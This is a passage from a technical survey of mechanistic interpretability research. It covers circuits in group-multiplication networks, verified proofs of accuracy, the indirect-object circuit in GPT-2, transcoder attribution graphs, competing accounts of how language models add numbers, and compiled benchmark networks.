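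The evidence about the hidden layer was less straightforward. The combined matrix ρ(ab) explained only 11.3% of the variance of the 119 units that used the standard representation, while the separate inputs explained about 77%. But removing the part that matched ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, and removing the parts for the separate inputs had no effect. Chughtai and colleagues identified which units matter and what information the output weights use from them, but did not work out how ReLU units could multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

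Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up but found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign. Instead, almost every hidden unit responded to each input with one of a few fixed values, and the value depended on only part of the shuffle.

Suppose the network has to combine a shuffle y with a shuffle x that follows it. One unit might test whether the two together move a card from position 2 to position 4. Let q be the position to which y moves the card in position 2, and let p be the position from which x moves a card to position 4. The combined shuffle moves the card from 2 to 4 exactly when p = q. The unit therefore only needs to compute

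ReLU(v(p) − v(q)),

where v gives each of the five positions a different value, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. A second unit computes ReLU(v(q) − v(p)). Both are at 0 only if p = q, as with the units that compare two items in the hand-built equality network.

The set of all shuffles that move a card from position 2 to position 4 is a coset, which gives the account its name. There are 25 such sets, one for each pair of starting and ending positions, and testing which of them contain a shuffle is enough to identify it. Other units used cosets that are harder to describe.

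Stander and colleagues tested the account on 128 networks. In 126 of them, deleting the units that did not follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. They also made several more specific interventions:

| Change | Average accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | about 22 |
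| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 0.000002 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | less than 0.000000000001 |

The last result is the most striking because the representation account gives no reason to expect an improvement. If each unit instead tests whether two values are equal, responding to any difference rather than only to positive ones should help. Stander and colleagues also argued that the scores match the traces only because the number of cosets that two shuffles share is correlated with the trace.

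### How both sides were partly right

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure in the weights that explains both sets of observations. In the standard representation of S₅, the five positions correspond to five evenly spaced vectors, and the matrix for a shuffle rearranges these vectors. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set. A unit projects the vectors onto one fixed direction, which gives each position p or q the value written v(p) or v(q) in the coset account.

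They also worked out the output weights. Up to a common scale, the unit that tests the move from position 2 to position 4 adds −0.8 to an answer that includes this move and +0.2 to an answer that does not. An active unit has ruled out its move, so it lowers the score of every answer that includes it. Adding the 25 units together gives each answer the score

constant − Σ ReLU(v(p) − v(q)),

where the sum covers the five moves in that answer.

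In this formula, p = q for all five moves when the answer is right, so nothing is subtracted. When the answer is wrong, the p's and the q's are the same five positions in different orders, so the five differences v(p) − v(q) add up to zero. If the values are all different, some of these differences are not zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the score. The right answer therefore always gets the highest score, and the network never has to multiply two matrices.

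The new account also explains why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one of S₅'s two representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common one and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs a unit for every pair of vectors, so the common one takes 25 of the network's 128 units and the other takes 100.

Both earlier observations about single units held in every network that Wu and colleagues examined. They proved that the two observations together are equivalent to the ρ-set pattern for one input's contribution to one unit. The dispute was therefore about how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained the ReLU step, and Stander and colleagues had not specified the values v, the output weights or the biases precisely enough to show that the network would get the right answer.

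Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. They concluded that the interventions' success was only weak evidence for the account, although failure would have been strong evidence against it. A closer look at the weights decided the question, along with a method for checking whether an explanation is precise enough to guarantee the network's accuracy.

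### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed this method with small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They write a program, the verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so the verifier can use the explanation as a guide but cannot assume it is true.

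The simplest verifier ignores the explanation, runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy. This is slow and soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A good explanation should allow a faster proof because it identifies inputs that the network handles in the same way. An explanation's grade depends on how much time it saves and how close the proof's guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

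Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their verifier works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the ρ-set circuit exactly.
2. Find the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other answer in the idealised network. The circuit is symmetrical, so one run is enough to find this for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.
3. Use the weights to calculate the most that the real network's scores could reduce this lead for each pair.
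4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the lead is 2 and the real scores could reduce it by at most 1.5, the real network must give the right answer. If they could reduce it by as much as 2.5, the verifier cannot count that pair as correct, even if the network gets it right.

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
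| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The accuracy guaranteed by the ρ-set explanation averaged 50.4%. It was near 100% for about half of the networks, but for most of the others the explanation guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not follow the explanation. In some, different units measured the vectors along different directions, and others had no units for some pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the guarantee averaged 91.7%.

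Requiring a proof has a considerable advantage over accepting an explanation that merely sounds right, because the failed proofs exposed networks that the researchers did not understand. But a low guarantee can also result from how the verifier was built. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn the coset account into a proof, and they acknowledge that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A guarantee of 0% therefore doesn't show that the coset account is false, and much of it is true.

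### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues call a key obstacle to short proofs "compounding structureless errors". Trained weights never match an explanation exactly, and the differences usually have no pattern that can be described briefly. The verifier can calculate their size, but the proof has to allow for the case where they all push towards the wrong answer.

For example, suppose that 100 leftover terms each change a score by 0.1, up or down at random. They mostly cancel, so their total is typically about 1, though it could be as large as 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but a worst-case proof cannot rule one out. In a network with several layers, each layer's errors also pass through the next, so the gap between the typical and the worst case can grow quickly.

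Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate the typical case instead of the worst one, but this would give up the guarantee that makes the method attractive. Their experiments used one-layer transformers without MLPs, and even there they could not shorten every part of the proof. For modular addition, Wu and colleagues report that Yip and colleagues used another insight to bound the errors efficiently. Yip and colleagues found that the ReLU units together approximate an integral, which helps explain the step that Nanda and colleagues had described only with formulas fitted to activations.

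By itself, a proof about a network's accuracy meets only the behavioural standard, because it concerns outputs and does not establish a mechanism. For example, one could prove that a network is right on at least 95% of pairs by running it on every input, without explaining how it computes its answers.

To get a high guarantee from a short proof, the verifier in Wu's study must show that the actual weights produce scores close to those of an idealised circuit whose workings are known. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that an informative guarantee of this kind generally requires an explanation of causes and mechanisms. This is a good reason to think that the successful proofs meet the mechanistic standard for the S₅ networks they cover, within the stated error. The proofs specify what each unit does, how its weights do it and why the units together give the right answer.

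A proof only has to preserve the details that matter for accuracy. Wu and colleagues often found several units doing the same job, whose contributions added up to the amount the circuit requires. A proof can treat these units as one and still give a tight guarantee, but it would then not predict what happens if one of them fails. A different explanation might also give an equally short proof, as when the same circuit can be described in terms of either matrices or cards.

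### Splitting the weights into parts

All these studies relied on a person noticing a pattern in the weights, and on existing mathematics for the task. Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts automatically. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reviews earlier approaches. Some researchers interpreted individual weights, and others used standard matrix factorisation methods, for example to divide an image classifier's weights into patterns that people could view.

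More recent methods choose the parts by testing what the network needs on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats all of the network's weights as one long vector θ and divides it into components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

The components must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be needed to produce the network's output on any one input. A component can include weights from many units and layers, so the method need not assume that each mechanism has its own units.

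The weights of the two-case XOR network, for example, divide naturally into one component for "A and not B", containing all the connections of hidden unit 1, and another for "B and not A", containing those of hidden unit 2. If the thresholds stay in place, the network needs only the first component to give the right output on (1, 0), only the second on (0, 1), and neither on (0, 0) or (1, 1).

The OR/AND network shows why the choice of ablations matters. On (1, 1), removing both the OR and AND components leaves the output at 0, which is correct. Someone who tested only this ablation would conclude that the network needs neither component. But removing just the AND component changes the output to 1, so the network depends on it when the OR component is present. Finding such cases requires testing different combinations of the components thought to be unnecessary.

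Nanda's modular addition network seems to have five natural parts, one for each frequency, but all five contribute to the scores on every input. A method that looks only for parts that some inputs don't need would have no basis for separating them.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the suitably modest claim that components with the right properties are good candidates for mechanisms. Such components could show which weights work together, which is one part of the mechanistic standard. A researcher would still have to explain what each component computes, as Wu and colleagues did when they showed why the sums of v(p) − v(q) always favour the right shuffle.

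## Circuits and replacement models in language models

Researchers could examine the card-shuffling networks unit by unit because each had only 128 hidden units and a single task. Language models have far more components, and one component may contribute to many tasks. Most studies therefore pick a narrow behaviour and first look for its circuit, the subset of components that produces it.

### A circuit for choosing a name

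The most studied circuit in a language model chooses between two names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification. They studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and proposed that the model follows a three-step rule:

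1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

They built test sentences from 15 templates and compared the two names' logits, which are the scores of possible next tokens before softmax. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

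To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used comparison sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Mark gave a drink to". These have the same grammar but no repeated name. Their method, path patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a test sentence and on its comparison sentence.
2. Choose a head and a later part of the model that might use its output.
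3. Run the test sentence again, but give that later part the head's output from the comparison sentence. Other heads still receive the original output.
4. Finish the run and record how much the logit difference changes.

Wang and colleagues started from the final output and worked backwards. Three heads in late layers, the name movers, directly raised the right name's logit and gave that name 59% of their attention on average. The researchers suspected that these heads copy whichever name they attend to. To check, they multiplied the internal state for a name by the weight matrix that determines what the head writes, then converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

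Four earlier heads keep the name movers from attending to "John". They pass on mainly the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. Altering the position signal from the heads that detect the repetition lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the four heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

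The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The token before | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token heads | The first "John", from the second | Signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | The token after the first "John" | Send the same signal by another route |
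| S-inhibition heads | The second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | "Mary" | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed the three name movers they had identified, to check for others, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Someone relying on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

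The account covers only attention heads. The researchers left every MLP running, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. They checked the weights only for the heads that copy names, and say they don't understand how the S-inhibition heads decide where to attend. The copying step comes close to meeting the mechanistic standard, but the evidence for the rest of the circuit comes from interventions and attention patterns.

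### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only circuit C works normally, and every other head has its average activation over the comparison sentences. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56. Wang and colleagues used F to define three tests:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit should perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.
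- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should still perform alike after losing the same set of heads K, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K in the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Every head should matter in some situation. For each head, there should be a set K such that removing the head as well as K noticeably changes the circuit's performance.

The completeness test can reveal that an explanation has missed a second circuit. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, either of which is enough to do a task. An explanation that includes only one of them passes the faithfulness test. But it fails the completeness test, because removing that circuit from both the explanation and the model leaves the explanation with nothing, while the model still succeeds using the other circuit.

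In the completeness test, the gap was small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but it reached 3.09 when they searched for the worst set. That is nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. The worst sets usually mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers could not interpret. In the minimality test, each head changed performance by at least 1% of the original logit difference, so some heads contribute very little.

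A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's performance, a better faithfulness score than the full circuit's. But removing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so a faithfulness score alone is a poor way to choose between explanations.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict failures. If the model finds the right name by discarding repeated ones, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. This is good evidence for the second step of the rule, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could have devised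 these sentences without knowing the circuit.

### How much the score depends on the test

To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to decide what to remove and what to put in its place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then repeated the test on Wang's circuit with small changes to the method:

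- Cutting individual connections between components gave much higher scores than replacing a component's whole output.
- Replacing activations with those from one comparison sentence gave lower scores than using an average.
- Replacing activations at every token position gave lower scores than leaving each head intact at the positions where the circuit uses it.

The original method gave 87%, while some others gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. The version that Miller and colleagues consider closest to Wang's hypothesis gave a median score well over 100%.

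The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. A reader can't tell from either figure that the circuit differs from the model on both sentences. In the real data, scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

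Some of these choices change what the experiment tests. Replacing a head's activations with their average over comparison sentences removes the information about which name is right but keeps the information that a name should come next. Setting them to zero removes both. Miller and colleagues conclude that one can't say which circuit is best for a set of sentences without specifying the ablation. The average is better for studying how the model chooses between two names, while zeros are better for also studying how it decides to output a name.

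Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three statistical tests of whether a circuit meets the ideal and applied them to Wang's circuit and three others found in trained transformers. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The docstring circuit predicts variable names in code documentation, and the induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

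| Circuit | Performs as well as the model | Removing it leaves nothing relevant | Has no unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | fails | fails | fails |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | fails | fails | fails |
| Docstring (toy transformer) | fails | fails | passes |
| Induction (toy transformer) | fails | passes | passes |

The first test is very strict because it only counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, which should be between 40% and 60% of the time. A circuit that scored very slightly lower on every sentence would fail. Failing the test of unnecessary connections is more informative. Shi and colleagues could cut about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

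Both GPT-2 circuits were still more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. This strongly supports the claim that these circuits matter to their tasks, but it doesn't justify calling either of them *the* circuit for its task.

Even a perfect circuit for right answers might not explain wrong ones. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose indirect object identification for a study of failure because GPT-2 small gets some sentences right and others wrong. Its accuracy in that study was 79.7%. (Wang's 99.3% is a different kind of figure, because it counts only which of the two names scored higher.)

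### Replacing the MLPs

Attention heads are large components, and their circuits can leave the MLPs unexplained. MLPs are hard to interpret neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore tried replacing MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder receives an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports training transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and using them to study the greater-than circuit.

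Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version at the AI company Anthropic. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The matrices E and D contain the learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces both the prediction error and the number of active features.

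The researchers trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised prediction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

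Replacing the research model's MLPs with the largest transcoder left its most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts the original model got wrong and easy prompts, on which it was more than 80% confident. Even so, a replacement model with 50% agreement doesn't meet the behavioural standard on these prompts.

To explain the output on a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected replacement model for that prompt. They add the difference between each MLP's real output and the replacement's prediction, and keep the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this agreement is not evidence for the explanation, because the corrections guarantee it even if the features are poor.

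They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the total weight along all the direct paths from s to t. Because attention is fixed, the connections into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold.

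The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features that promote "DAG".

A full graph can have millions of connections. Cutting the number of nodes to about a tenth typically loses 20% of the behaviour explained. The error terms remain, and nobody knows what they represent or where they come from. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt, and the rest began in error terms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for drawing such graphs, accordingly says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

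### Checking a graph in the original model

Since the corrected model matches the original by construction, the evidence must come from interventions on the original. For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a group of features and measured the effect on the others. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicts.

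More broadly, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the original and in the corrected replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

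These results support the graphs as rough guides to which features affect which. They are weaker evidence for a whole chain of steps, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the layer where the effect was greatest. The researchers also kept attention fixed during the interventions, so they could not detect effects on where the model attends.

Because attention is held fixed, a graph also can't explain why the model attended to a particular word. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction depends on the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. The indirect-object circuit would present a similar problem, since its main steps determine where the name movers attend. Error terms can leave even more unexplained. Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled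 spelling, for malicious software. In the graph for that request, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study various behaviours in Haiku. Such studies depend on the replacement model working the same way as the original, which it can fail to do even when it predicts the original's outputs perfectly.

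### The same output by a different computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately, using one ReLU unit for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, throughout the training data. When this input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised it and produced the whole answer. Training favours this shortcut because it needs one active feature instead of three.

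The shortcut gives the right answer for the repeated input, but it computes that answer differently from the original network. Suppose the feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and sends the result to all three outputs, and no other feature is active on inputs near (1, 1, 1). On (1, 1, 1), the transcoder correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.9, the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), but the original network gives (0.9, 1, 1) because each of its outputs depends only on the corresponding input.

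Olah therefore tried penalising differences in how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. This removed the memorising feature but slightly distorted some of the others. He calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a good match on the training data doesn't guarantee the same mechanism.

In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* described how the transcoders could match the behaviour of a toy model of logical operations while rewriting its multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations.

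To see why training might favour this, suppose a network's first MLP computes "A and B", and its second combines that result with C to compute "A and B and C". When all three inputs are 1, a transcoder that copies these steps has two active features, one for each result. A cross-layer transcoder can use just one, which detects all three inputs at the first layer and writes both results. (Another feature can cover the case where A and B are 1 but C is 0.) Both layers' outputs are then correct, but the graph contains one step where the network takes two. Overwriting the value of "A and B" between the layers would reveal the difference, because this can change the network's final result but not the transcoder's.

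Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that cross-layer features shorten paths. In graphs for an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. They regard this mostly as an advantage, since a graph with fewer repeated features is easier to read, but they also say that the shortening can hide steps in which features for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" strengthen each other. A cross-layer graph is therefore risky evidence of how many steps a model takes to reach an answer.

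### Three accounts of addition

Researchers have used all these tools to explain how language models add ordinary numbers, and their explanations seem incompatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a version of the clock algorithm from the modular addition networks. They found that the residual stream at a number *a* closely follows a linear combination of nine quantities: *a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix, because as *a* increases, the representation moves around four circles while also moving along a line.

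To add 36 and 59 with these circles, the model would add their angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 6/10 of a turn and 59 is at 9/10. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 95/100 of a turn, which is the position for 95.

The main evidence comes from activation patching in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced its state at the first number with the state for a different number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the new sum by 8.34. Copying only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while copying a fitted polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no comparable effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the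 helix to represent the numbers it adds.

The evidence that the model adds by rotating these helices is less direct. After the middle layers, the model's state at the end of the prompt fits a helix for a + b, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take as compelling evidence for the clock algorithm. But a model that represents numbers on helices might well represent the answer on one however it computed it. They also fitted helices to the outputs of attention heads and MLPs and to the inputs of single neurons, which is more relevant to how the model computes the answer.

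Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, and used patching to find the circuit. When they kept the circuit and replaced everything else with averages, the model retained 96% of the right answer's logit, on a scale where replacing every component scores zero. In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to keep this score high.

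Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an answer in a certain range or two odd operands. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it slightly promoted the correct answer, 158, and other neurons narrowed the answer down further. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. They counted a match if the overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and the problems that fit the pattern exceeded 0.6, so the patterns are approximate descriptions.

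Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graph for 36 + 59 has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer with different precision. On the last-digit path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes answers ending in 5. Another path leads to features for sums near 92. The only number ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer.

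Features for particular pairs of digits are useful because a single feature cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Let its input before the threshold be u(x) + v(y), where u and v can be any functions. A feature for "the sum is 5" should have a positive input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)],

so at least one of the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must also be positive. The feature would then respond to a wrong sum. Features for particular pairs provide the missing intermediate step.

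Interventions supported the claim that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, but the estimates of size remained mostly intact. The model then answered 98. When they suppressed the feature for 9, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the last digit of the first answer, but it predicts 92 for the second. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

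When asked how it added 36 and 59, however, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The graph suggests that it instead combines a last digit with an estimate of the sum's size, which doesn't require a carry. Claude presumably learned to describe addition from explanations that people wrote, while its own method developed separately because it produced right answers. Claude's description is therefore poor evidence of how it added the numbers, even though the method it describes is correct.

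| Study | Models | Numbers | Main evidence | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 to 99 | Copying fitted helices between runs | 86% of the effect of copying the full state of one number in GPT-J |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 0 to 1,000, including answers, in Llama-3-8B | Patching, then classifying neurons | Circuit keeps 96% of the right answer's normalised logit; patterns fit 91% of its top neurons |
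| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 18-layer research model | 0 to 99 | Graph for 36 + 59 and interventions; features compared across 10,000 sums | Not measured for the simplified graph |

The percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't show which account is best. The 96%, for example, applies to the whole circuit, which could be right even if the heuristics described its neurons badly.

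### Where the accounts really differ

Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and so did Nikankin and colleagues. The level at which each study describes the model explains more of it. Suppose a neuron receives cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum, and is active if this exceeds 0.9. The cosine is 1 when s ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron is active exactly when s ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would be right to describe this neuron by its cosine input, and Nikankin and colleagues would be right to describe it as detecting sums that end in 5.

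The features in Claude partly fit both descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues regard the paths they found as roughly a high-precision and a low-precision version of the clock, and many of the features resemble Nikankin's heuristics. But they also found features for answers that begin with 9 or 95, which waves do not describe well. Simple heuristics also feed into more precise ones, so the calculation is more organised than "bag" suggests.

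The three accounts broadly agree that models use different methods to compute the last digit and the rough size of an answer, then combine the results. None of the accounts involves carrying a one, and the separate search for a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B found only a direction that the model hardly depended on.

The studies still disagree about whether the parts form one general procedure or a loose collection of heuristics. One could test this by moving the first number one step around the period-10 circle and leaving the rest of its state alone. If GPT-J uses the clock, the answer's last digit should go up by one (or from 9 to 0) whatever the second number is. If it uses heuristics, the change might work for some second numbers and fail for others, because the heuristics may cover some pairs better than others.

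## Tests on networks whose rule is known

When two studies give different explanations of how a language model adds numbers, there is no known answer to check them against, which also makes it hard to judge the methods the studies used. To find out whether a method recovers true circuits, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know.

Developers of automatic circuit searches used to compare their results with circuits that people had found by hand, most often Wang's circuit for choosing a name. That circuit is an unreliable standard. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) swapped the activations of one component of GPT-2 small at a time and found that some components outside the circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. A search that correctly included one of these outside components would be scored as having made an error.

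### Compiling a program into weights

One way to get a network whose rule is known is to start with a program and work out weights that carry it out. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. It turns operations that act on each token separately into MLPs, and operations that select positions and average a value over them into attention heads.

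Their main example calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x", including the current one. The program has three steps:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

On the input "x a c x", it works like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
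| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled transformer's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the output. The first MLP writes the marks, and the second attention layer averages them. The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing, but the architecture requires them.

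The attention weights have to average the selected positions evenly. By default, the compiler scores each selected position 100 and each unselected one 0. Softmax makes attention proportional to e raised to the score. At position 3, the three selected tokens therefore get almost exactly 1/3 each, and the fourth gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much as any of them.

This network meets the mechanistic standard by construction, but it looks very different from a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and every variable has its own dimension. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to compress compiled networks by learning a projection into fewer dimensions. The "x" counter performed about as well with six dimensions as with 14.

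A compressed sorting network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs differed from the original's. Their average cosine similarity was only about 0.8, even though training had penalised such differences. The original used a separate dimension for each position to which a number could move, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The compressed network may still follow the same algorithm under a new alignment map, but the compiler's labels no longer describe its mechanism exactly.

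### Training a network to respect a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted known circuits in networks with more natural weights. They took a program, assigned each of its steps to an attention head or MLP in a new transformer, and left the remaining components without a role. Training then reduced three kinds of error:

- **Behaviour.** Without any intervention, the output should be correct.
- **Interchange.** After an interchange intervention on a component with a role, the output should match the program's output after the same intervention on the corresponding step.
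- **Strictness.** After an interchange intervention on a component without a role, the output should still be correct for the base input.

Geiger and colleagues had already trained networks with the behaviour and interchange errors. A small example shows why strictness matters. Suppose the rule is 3x + 2 and the network computes

h₁ = 3x + 2, h₂ = x, h₃ = x, output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

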